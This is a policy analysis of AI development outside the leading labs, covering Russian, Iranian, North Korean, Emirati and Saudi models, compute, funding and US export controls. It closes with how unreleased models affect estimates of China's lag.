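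Developers often disclose that they built on another developer's model. The model card for *T-pro-it-1.0*, an earlier T-Bank model, names Qwen 2.5 as its base. Yandex's technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), states that Alice AI LLM began as Qwen3-235B-A22B. In contrast, Sber's *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* describes those models as trained "without relying on foreign base weights".

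Claims that a model was built "from scratch" need checking, because some developers use the phrase loosely. *Borealis* (Ilya, Ksenia and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a Russian and English audio model assembled from a Qwen language model and OpenAI's Whisper. Developers also have a commercial reason to stress originality, because a 2022 Russian presidential decree barred state bodies from using foreign software on critical infrastructure starting in January 2025.

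An analyst can start with the number of training tokens. T-Bank further trained T-pro-it-1.0 on about 140 billion tokens, far too few to build a good 32-billion-parameter model from scratch. Yandex used 17.5 trillion for the main stage of its new model, about 125 times as many.

Matching layer sizes are the usual sign that one model was adapted from another, but they can also appear when a developer copies only the published design. Yandex's new model has 48 layers, a width of 2,048 and 512 "experts" (sub-networks) per layer, of which it uses ten for each token, plus one that is always on. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has the same numbers. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex took the Qwen3-Next design as its baseline, changed parts of it and trained the result from random values, not from the values Qwen3-Next had learned.

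Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, help trace a model's origin mainly when they match, because two labs are very unlikely to arrive independently at the same list of 150,000 word pieces. A different tokenizer proves little, because a developer can replace the original when adapting a model. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes an adapted model whose tokenizer has more Cyrillic pieces, so it processes Russian text in fewer steps.

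For open-weight models, the best test is to compare the weights themselves. If A and B are corresponding matrices from two models, their similarity is

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

The similarity score is close to 1 for a lightly adapted copy and should be close to 0 for models that started from different random values. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, the similarity expected by chance is about 0.0005. Heavy retraining lowers the score. So does reordering the neurons, which a developer could do to hide a copy without changing how the model behaves. Analysts can get around reordering by comparing summary statistics for each layer, but these are easier to dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group used such statistics to argue that Huawei's Pangu Pro had come from a Qwen model. Huawei denied it, and other researchers questioned the method.

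Sber also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A series of checkpoints that starts out performing badly, improves steadily and resembles no other lab's weights would be very hard to fake. Sber's claim is believable partly because outsiders could easily disprove it if it were false.

A model's training data may come from other models. Sber's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* model card mentions about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text written by language models. If those models were foreign, GigaChat is partly distilled from them.

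### How far behind the Russian models are

Independent results are scarce. *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no outside evaluator had tested the model by 28 November, two days after its release. Outsiders making a rough estimate therefore have to compare Sber's scores with those that American labs reported for their own models.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | First leading American model to score as well | Lag |
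|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 71.3% | GPT-5.3-Codex, 77.3% (February 2026) | Almost 10 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% (November 2025) | 12 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 23.9% | Grok 4, 25.4% without tools (July 2025) | Over 16 months |

All three tests are public, and open-weight models tend to lag further on private ones. The labs also used different agent software, which can shift a score by several points. On DeepSWE, a test of longer programming jobs, GigaChat 4 scored 35.4%, while DeepSeek's much cheaper V4.1-Flash scored 74.3%. A lag of about 15 months is a reasonable guess, but results from a private test could easily change that estimate by half a year.

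Results for the previous GigaChat support the same conclusion. Sber's July 2026 model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* lists an average score of 60.1 on 15 tests, compared with 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek had released V3.2 the previous December, so Sber was at least seven months behind DeepSeek. CAISI later put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind the American leaders, and adding the two lags puts Sber about 15 months behind them. Sber chose the tests, though, and several are in Russian.

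Sber's documents also give different SWE-bench Verified scores for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, 42.6% in the model card and 64.7% in the GigaChat 4 report. GigaChat 3.5 had separate versions for quick answers and for reasoning. The card covers the quick version, so the higher score may belong to the reasoning version. Until Sber explains the difference, these scores are not a reliable measure of how fast its models are improving.

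Russian models compare better with foreign ones on Russian-language tests, because they know more about Russia. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra beat DeepSeek V3.2 by 81.0% to 78.3% on RuBQ, a set of factual questions in Russian, but scored less than half as much as DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench. Yandex's new model likewise beat DeepSeek's V4-Flash base model by 86.5% to 83.2% on WikiWebFacts, a Russian test that Yandex wrote, but lost by 79.0% to 89.4% on TriviaQA, an English one. A Russian company choosing a customer-service model may reasonably care more about the Russian results.

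Yandex's most striking scores need even more care. The model solved 96.7% of the problems in a 2026 mathematics contest, but Yandex counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would score about the same, since 1 − 0.9^32 ≈ 0.97. The score shows what the model might achieve with further training, but it doesn't measure how often a user would get the right answer by asking once.

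The GigaChat team submitted the entry for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra on the Russian leaderboard MERA, and Sber helped found the industry alliance behind MERA, so the leaderboard is not a fully independent check. Yandex also supplied the main comparison for its closed Alice AI LLM Flash, finding that the model beat OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini in 56% of business tasks, according to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026). Even if outsiders confirmed that result, it would put Yandex level with a cheap American model, not a leading one.

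### Chips since 2022

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia when the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, and Nvidia stopped selling there in March. Russia can't make substitutes because its leading chip factory, Mikron, makes chips with a process of about 90 nanometres, which was new in the early 2000s.

The last good public count of Russian companies' AI chips is from November 2021, when they were still submitting new machines to the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Yandex had three machines on the list, with a total of 3,776 Nvidia A100s, and Sber's newest machine had more than 700. Together these chips amount to about 1,400 H100 equivalents (H100e).

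Yandex could have trained its new model on its old A100s in about 11 days if they ran at 30% of their peak speed. The model therefore isn't evidence that Yandex has obtained any chips since the invasion.

GigaChat 4 is. Antipov reports that Sber raised its target for pretraining from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, which gives:

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP

A training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would use about one and a half times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, and half the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. Sber's 700 A100s would need more than two years to complete it. About 3,000 H100s could do it in two months at V3's training efficiency.

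According to the model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber trained the model in "native FP8", an 8-bit number format that Nvidia's A100 doesn't support in hardware. The H100, Nvidia's first data-centre chip with FP8 support, reached customers after Nvidia had left the Russian market. Sber must have bought newer chips through intermediaries, rented them abroad, or used another maker's chips that support FP8.

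Intermediaries exist. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia in five months. Each server holds eight chips of the H100's class, so the shipments could have contained almost 8,900 chips, three times the estimate for GigaChat 4. The customs records listed trading companies as the buyers and didn't show who ended up with the servers.

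Russia's official plans are small by international standards. Its AI strategy, revised in February 2024, aims to raise the country's supercomputing capacity from 0.073 exaFLOP per second in 2022 to at least 1 by 2030. The starting figure matches the combined scores of Russia's seven machines on the TOP500 list, so officials were probably measuring in 64-bit arithmetic, as the list does. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer scored 0.561 with 14,400 H100s. At that rate, the Russian target equals about 26,000 H100s, a third of the estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger.

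Progress towards the target is hard to check, partly because companies that import restricted chips have good reason not to publish how many they have. Moscow State University opened an AI supercomputer in 2023 with a claimed speed of 400 petaFLOP per second. That is equivalent to about 400 H100s if the university meant 16-bit arithmetic, and it can't be added to the 64-bit total.

### Money, ownership and people

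Money probably limits Sber less than chips do. *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026), an article in the newspaper Vedomosti, cites experts who put the cost of developing Sber's largest model at 4–6 billion roubles, or roughly $50–75 million. Renting H100s for the main run at $2 an hour each would cost about $8 million. The rest could cover experiments, staff and the higher price of chips bought through intermediaries. Even the upper estimate is less than 0.4% of Sber's 2024 profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles.

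The Russian federal government's AI project had a budget of 31.5 billion roubles for 2021–24, including money from outside the state budget. Sber's own resources are far larger. They are also hard to separate from state money, because the state's National Wealth Fund owns 50% plus one share of the bank. Unlike a Chinese lab with a 5% state stake, Sber can't plausibly call itself private. The state doesn't own Yandex or T-Bank in the same way, though both depend on its goodwill. Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024 for about $5.4 billion, far less than it would have fetched before the war.

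State control also has a drawback for Sber, which is under American blocking sanctions. Faisal warns that people in the United States should check the rules before downloading GigaChat 4. Having to do so may put off some of the outside testers whose results Sber needs.

Russia has lost many of its specialists. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the total, had left that year and not come back. Most of them don't build AI models, and he said 80% still worked for Russian companies. Yandex's former parent company kept a cloud business outside Russia, now called Nebius, with about 1,300 staff, many of them former Yandex engineers.

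The emigration hasn't stopped the labs from working. Sber produced three versions of its flagship model between about March and November 2026, and Yandex says it took about six months to prepare and train its new model. To measure the loss, an analyst could trace the contributors named in Yandex's report, as researchers did with DeepSeek's authors. That would show who stayed and who is new, but it would miss people who left before they could contribute.

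### What Russia gets from China

At the end of 2024, President Putin ordered the government and Sber to work with China on AI. In February 2025, Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters that the bank planned joint research with Chinese scientists.

The cooperation between Russian and Chinese labs that outsiders can verify consists of Russian models using methods that Chinese labs publish for everyone. Yandex started from an Alibaba design and used a form of attention from Moonshot and an expert-routing method from DeepSeek. GigaChat 4 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention to handle long documents. Using these methods requires no agreement, so it isn't evidence of a special relationship.

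Chinese chips would be a better sign. Huawei is already under American sanctions, so they do little to deter it from selling to Russia, but Chinese labs want more of its Ascend chips than it can make. In late 2026, Russian developers' technical documents still point to Nvidia. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes training software that runs on Nvidia's CUDA, and Sber's instructions for running GigaChat 4 call for 16 Nvidia H100s.

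### Iran

Iran unveiled a prototype of its national AI platform in March 2025. The vice-president for science, Hossein Afshin, led the project, and researchers at Sharif University of Technology did much of the work. Officials stressed that the platform would run on servers inside Iran and keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. That is an advantage in Iran, where the authorities cut most people off during the war with Israel in June 2025 and again during the protests of January 2026.

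A domestic platform can offer translation, speech recognition and a chatbot while running weights that Meta or Alibaba published. To show that Iran had trained its own model, the platform's developers would need to publish weights, or at least a token count and a description of the hardware. Iranian developers outside the project have been open about which models they built on. Part AI included the name of Meta's model in Dorna-Llama3-8B-Instruct, and Maral, another Persian model, is an adaptation of Mistral's. Both have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as GigaChat 4.

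Iran has been under American sanctions for much longer than Russia and had far less computing power to begin with. Simorgh, the national supercomputer that opened in 2021, had a stated speed of 0.56 petaFLOP per second. If that is a 64-bit figure, about 15 H100s would match it. Officials later spoke of spending $115 million from the National Development Fund on AI. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would buy about 3,800 H100s, enough to repeat a training run of GigaChat 4's size in under two months. But the money also had to cover other AI work, and smuggled chips cost more, so the announced budget is weak evidence of a working cluster.

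Iran's universities train strong mathematicians and engineers, but many leave for graduate study abroad. War has made it harder to develop AI in Iran and harder for outsiders to assess it. Foreign testers can't easily reach a service that works only on Iran's domestic network, so they may be unable to tell how good its model is.

### Belarus and North Korea

The United States extended its chip restrictions to Belarus in March 2022, a week after imposing them on Russia. Belarus once had a large software export industry, but many of its programmers left after the crackdown of 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine. It is most likely to get a large model through Russia. In 2025 Sergei Glazyev, the senior official of the two countries' Union State, announced plans for a joint AI system based on "traditional values". This system could simply be a fine-tuned version of GigaChat, whose licence permits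 fine-tuning.

North Korea is the hardest of these states to observe. Its scientists publish some machine-learning research, including work with Chinese co-authors, but a paper on image recognition is weak evidence of whether the country could train a large language model. A 2017 UN resolution bans the sale of electrical equipment to North Korea, which covers AI servers. Smugglers could still bring in a few hundred chips unnoticed, enough to run and adapt a published model but not to train a frontier one in a reasonable time.

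The evidence that North Koreans use other countries' models is much better. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that a North Korean hacking group had used OpenAI's models to research targets and draft phishing messages. In August 2025 Anthropic described North Korean workers who used Claude to get remote programming jobs at American companies under false identities, and then to do the work. Some apparently couldn't write basic code without it.

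## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia can legally buy the American chips that Russia has to get by other means, and they have the money and electricity to run them, but neither has a frontier lab. By early December 2026, builders had finished the first 200 megawatts of a planned 5,000-megawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. In September, HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, had 1.1 megawatts running in its Nvidia-based cloud. K2 Think V2, an Emirati model from January 2026, was about 16 months behind the leading American models on a public science test.

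### Who owns the labs and the funds

Three organisations in Abu Dhabi train large models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute, makes the Falcon series. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the government founded in 2019, makes the K2 models. G42, a technology group, works with the university on the Arabic-language Jais models and builds data centres through its subsidiary Khazna.

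Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42. He also chairs MGX, which G42 and the sovereign investor Mubadala founded in 2024 to buy stakes in AI companies. MGX raised $49 billion for a new fund in July 2026, according to *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. G42 has outside shareholders, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. But because the national security adviser chairs it, G42 is much harder to describe as a private firm than DeepSeek is.

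Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched HUMAIN in May 2025. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, reportedly completed its purchase of 49% of HUMAIN in November 2026 with a $2.6 billion cash injection, and PIF kept the other 51% (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). The Saudi state owns nearly all of Aramco, so the sale mainly gave HUMAIN a second state shareholder with plenty of cash.

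### The models

TII came closest to the frontier in September 2023 with Falcon 180B, which it trained from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) used more computing to train Falcon 180B than DeepSeek used for V3 fifteen months later. TII rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips from Amazon. Falcon 180B led Hugging Face's ranking of open models and generally scored between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. TII has since concentrated on much smaller models. The largest Falcon-H1, from 2025, has 34 billion parameters. In October 2026, TII released three more models, including one named Falcon Emirati, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي"* (2026).

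MBZUAI's K2 models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. In September 2025, the university and G42 launched K2 Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, as a rival to much larger reasoning models. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that K2 Think's training data included some of the problems used to test it. K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, uses the university's own 70-billion-parameter base model, which it trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Training the base model took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly as much as Sber's GigaChat 4.

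MBZUAI reported that K2 Think V2 scored about 73% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions. OpenAI's o1-preview reached that level in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% in January 2025. The university used about one and a half times as much computing as DeepSeek to get a similar score a year later, so a lack of chips doesn't explain the gap. In CAISI's tests a few months later, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, K2 Think V2 scored about half as high as the best American model of the time.

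The university's newest models, K2 Horizon, may have narrowed the gap. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) describes six models, released in September. Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, adds that one is small enough to run on a watch. "Fully open" means the university also publishes the training data and code, which few Chinese labs do. Publishing them lets outsiders check claims about how a model was trained, but it doesn't make the model more capable.

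ALLaM, the main Saudi model series, and Jais are both designed for Arabic speakers. The first Jais model, from 2023, had 13 billion parameters and was trained from scratch. Some later versions were built on Meta's Llama 2, but the developers say they trained the 70-billion-parameter Jais 2, from December 2025, from scratch again. The Saudi government's data and AI authority started ALLaM, and its 2024 paper covers both models built on Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. HUMAIN launched its chatbot in August 2025 with a 34-billion-parameter ALLaM model but didn't release the weights, so outsiders couldn't compare it with other models as they can GigaChat. HUMAIN also works with Nvidia's open Nemotron models, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.

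A good Arabic model can be useful domestically without being near the frontier, but DW reports that Arabic models still have quality problems. It also cites an Atlantic Council study that does not place the UAE in the top tier of countries for AI engineers, even though salaries there are competitive with Silicon Valley's.

### Planned and working capacity

Announcements in both countries run far ahead of construction. The table covers the main projects.

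| Project | Planned capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 MW | First 200 MW built; commissioning under way in December |
| Khazna, Ajman (UAE) | 100 MW | Works complete; handover due |
| HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud | 35.1 MW by 2027 | 1.1 MW operating in September |
| HUMAIN and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1,500 MW | First 100 MW under construction |
| HUMAIN, Al-Saad site in Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender in October |

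The Abu Dhabi campus includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and other American partners. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the first two buildings have entered commissioning, in which engineers test the power, cooling and computers before customers use them. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports the same and also mentions the Ajman site. At full size, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

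HUMAIN's cloud is tiny by comparison. Ismail (2026) reports in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* that customers were using over 90% of its 1.1 megawatts. At the density HUMAIN plans for its next Nvidia B300s, 1.1 megawatts would power about 470 chips, or roughly 1,200 H100e. Yandex and Sber together had more than that in 2021. HUMAIN has other hardware, including 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators and a data centre with 19,000 Groq chips that Aramco planned to contribute, but both kinds of chip are for running models rather than training large ones.

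HUMAIN's targets are hard to compare because they keep changing. In November 2025 it announced up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them in the United States. In October 2026 it announced a plan for up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, most of which still depended on final agreements. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) notes that HUMAIN didn't say whether this was in addition to earlier targets. Of the 84 megawatts, 50 would go to an unnamed American customer and 34 to HUMAIN. HUMAIN's share seems to be part of an earlier target, since those 34 megawatts plus the 1.1 already running equal the 35.1 it announced in September.

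Some deadlines have also slipped. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* reported that HUMAIN had promised to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam, each of up to 100 megawatts, in the second quarter of 2026. HUMAIN was still looking for a contractor for a Riyadh site of that size in October, though it may not be the same one (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)). Work at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, began only around September (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)).

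### Money announced and money spent

Neither G42 nor MGX publishes full accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $30 billion the press quotes for Stargate UAE has been spent. MGX invests around the world, so its $49 billion isn't a budget for Emirati labs.

The Saudi commitments are easier to follow. Aramco agreed to pay HUMAIN about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026. In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend HUMAIN up to $667 million (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks the loans down into $293 million for about 25 megawatts of chips and $373 million for grid connections that could eventually serve a gigawatt. Neither side has disclosed how much HUMAIN has drawn. The loans grew out of a non-binding $1.2 billion plan announced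 in January, just over half of which is now under signed contract.

HUMAIN aims for three gigawatts by 2030. The Riyadh tender, at an estimated $1 billion for 100 megawatts, implies a construction cost of $10 million per megawatt. The chip loan implies another $11.7 million per megawatt. At those rates, three gigawatts would cost about $65 billion, 20 times the total of Aramco's cash and the two loans. The true cost is probably higher, because the chip loan is about $27,000 per chip, which is unlikely to cover a B300 and its share of a server. HUMAIN also planned to raise $2.5 billion from investors, but that would cover only a small part of the cost.

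### What Washington allows

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia since 2023, mainly because it feared the chips would end up in China or serve Chinese customers. G42 was the chief worry because it had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides, and by February 2024 it had sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft's investment followed in April, with security commitments backed by the US and UAE governments.

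In 2025, G42 helped launch a model built on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. The claim that the UAE severed all AI ties with China in 2023, which DW cites from a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, is therefore too strong. But downloading Qwen doesn't put American chips at risk, so G42's change of hardware suppliers mattered more for its chip licences.

The licences still came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says that G42 had wanted 100,000 a year, and that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached it by July 2026. The approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency firm founded by the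 Trump and Witkoff families. Members of Congress have scrutinised the timing, but it doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the decision.

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the same export category as many NATO allies. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for AI chips and exempts only listed recipients. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) also highlights this limit. Just Security describes the result more broadly, as "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology for the UAE government and G42.

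| Recipient | AI chips under the July rule |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | No licence needed |
| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to look on applications favourably |
| Other companies in the UAE | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list |
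| HUMAIN and other Saudi buyers | Licence needed |

G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply for approval. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The UAE also renewed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and organisations that depend on government grants, so it may not cover MBZUAI.

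Just Security's main objection is that the old licences limited Chinese companies' remote access to chips in the UAE, and those limits no longer apply when no licence is needed. The November rule on remote access probably restores some of those limits, because it covers large rentals to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. It doesn't address small rentals or the theft of model weights from a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

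### The war with Iran

Iranian drones and missiles damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target in a published video. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. Amazon's service in the region was still degraded in September.

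The war seems to have had little effect on the campus's first phase. Builders finished the two buildings about 19 months after the groundbreaking, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Just Security's contributors estimate that the UAE took an average of 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre before the war. Commissioning will add some time, but the project can't be far behind schedule.

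Later phases may look different. Reuters reported in September that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller sites around the country, some underground and with air defences. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, notes that Reuters relied on six unnamed people and couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the plan or what it would cost.

The added costs look manageable individually but matter more together. A security company told Fattah and colleagues that walls and server protection add 5–7% to the cost of a data centre, though the company sells such products. In Just Security's model, a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs and annual war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending are enough, combined, to push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. On a $30 billion project, the insurance would cost $150 million a year.

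Investors disagree about how much the Iran war matters. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran failed to scare the Gulf states off, and the continued building supports that view. An adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred but some foreign investors preferred to wait. Amazon has since promised up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028, a small commitment for a company of its size.

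Official accounts of damage from Iranian strikes may be unreliable. DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly played down the strikes' effects. Satellite images and the cloud companies' service notices are better evidence than official statements.

### Frontier power, landlord or customer

The case for calling the UAE an emerging frontier power rests on chips that its own companies control. G42's 35,000 Blackwells, if all arrive, would equal about 87,500 H100 equivalents (H100e), slightly more than the estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger. At 40% of peak speed, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month. MBZUAI has also shown that it can train a large model from scratch, and G42 wants to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

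Abu Dhabi has had enough computing power for a serious model since 2023, but its labs still fell further behind, so the constraint is more likely to be people. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with more than half of Saudi Arabia's. Foreign staff can leave quickly, for example because of a war.

The UAE's role in the Abu Dhabi campus is better described as that of a landlord. OpenAI will decide what to train or run on the chips it uses there, and the Emiratis will be paid for buildings and power. In Saudi Arabia, 60% of HUMAIN's latest Nvidia plan is for one American customer. Landlords have some leverage, because a tenant can't easily move a gigawatt of equipment and access to scarce electricity is valuable. But they need tenants, and OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites. Winston Ma,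 an investor and New York University professor quoted by Fattah and colleagues, warns of "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

Some see the Gulf states as dependent customers because Washington can change the terms at any time. HUMAIN needs a licence for each purchase, and G42's exemption has an expiry date. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so even a country with a full data centre has to keep buying. Hosting American companies is also dangerous, since Iran cited US support for the Gulf's AI industry as its reason for the attacks (Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*).

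The Gulf states and American AI labs arguably depend on each other. State-backed Gulf investors are significant backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and American labs would struggle to replace that money quickly. These stakes may make officials in Washington more willing to listen to the Gulf states, but they don't give those states the ability to build a frontier model.

Hosting chips doesn't make either state a frontier power by the definition used here. The UAE hosts other companies' chips at its campus and buys its own through G42, while Saudi Arabia so far mostly buys chips but plans to host them for others. A K2 or Falcon model within a year of the leaders on a held-out benchmark would change that assessment for the UAE. Selling most of G42 to American investors would support it, because Abu Dhabi would be giving up majority ownership of its main AI company to keep its supply of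 chips.

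## What outside observers could miss

Unreleased models are probably the largest source of error in estimates of China's lag, and could make the true lag up to three months longer than the measured one. Outsiders can't rule out a secret national project, but one small enough to hide would have far less computing power than the leading American labs.

### Models that labs haven't released

Most comparisons date a model by its release, although its developer may have been using it for months by then. If the holding time is the period between first internal use and release, then:

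true lag = measured lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long American labs hold models before releasing them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, a model of about the same strength, in June, three and a half months after the staff got Mythos Preview. The February version may have differed from the one Anthropic announced.

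Outsiders have no comparable dates for Chinese labs. Two to four weeks is a reasonable guess, since start-ups earn nothing from unreleased models, and scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing could add a month to American labs' schedules. On that assumption, the six-month lag CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 would really be 6.5 to 9 months. The upper figure is probably too high, because Mythos Preview's hacking skills made it unusual.

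Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* likewise warns that its figure probably understates the gap whenever closed labs have stronger unreleased models. In July scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 seemed close mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models. That explanation now looks less complete, because OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, yet UK AISI found in December that the gap in cyber skills had broadly held.

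Chinese labs could also have stronger models that they have not released, but there is little sign of it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang predicted in June that China would match Mythos by the end of the year. A lab that already had such a model would have less reason to name a date six months away. A Chinese release far above the trend of earlier ones would suggest that labs had been holding models back, but K3 was almost exactly on that trend.

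### If Chinese labs stop publishing weights

If labs stopped publishing weights, outsiders could no longer test models in private, and analysts would lose most parameter counts. Recent Chinese models use between 16 and 104 billion parameters per token, and plausible training token counts range from 15.5 to 36 trillion. An analyst who knew neither number for a new model could be wrong about its training compute by a factor of 15.

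Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to Chinese AI models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that the Commerce Ministry began leading in June 2026, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu taking part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable models inside China. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, judged that officials were converging on a tiered system. Labs could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Foreign testers might then have no lawful access to the best models. The ministry's October draft was milder, since it would automatically approve open-source technology.

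The labs' behaviour has changed less. Axios reported that Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and K3.1 Pro's weights also came out 11 days after its announcement. MiniMax's promised release of M4's weights will be the next test. Longer delays, or small open models from labs that keep their flagships closed, would be the first signs of a retreat from open weights.

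If Chinese labs generally stopped releasing open models, the labs would suffer too. aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the industry who say that other Chinese labs keep up by building on DeepSeek's open models and doing their own later training.

### What military purchases reveal

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its requests to suppliers. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) examined procurement documents that mention DeepSeek and found that the PLA was adopting it. PLA experts want to build it into command, communications, intelligence and surveillance systems. Some powerful institutions support this, while others doubt that DeepSeek is useful enough.

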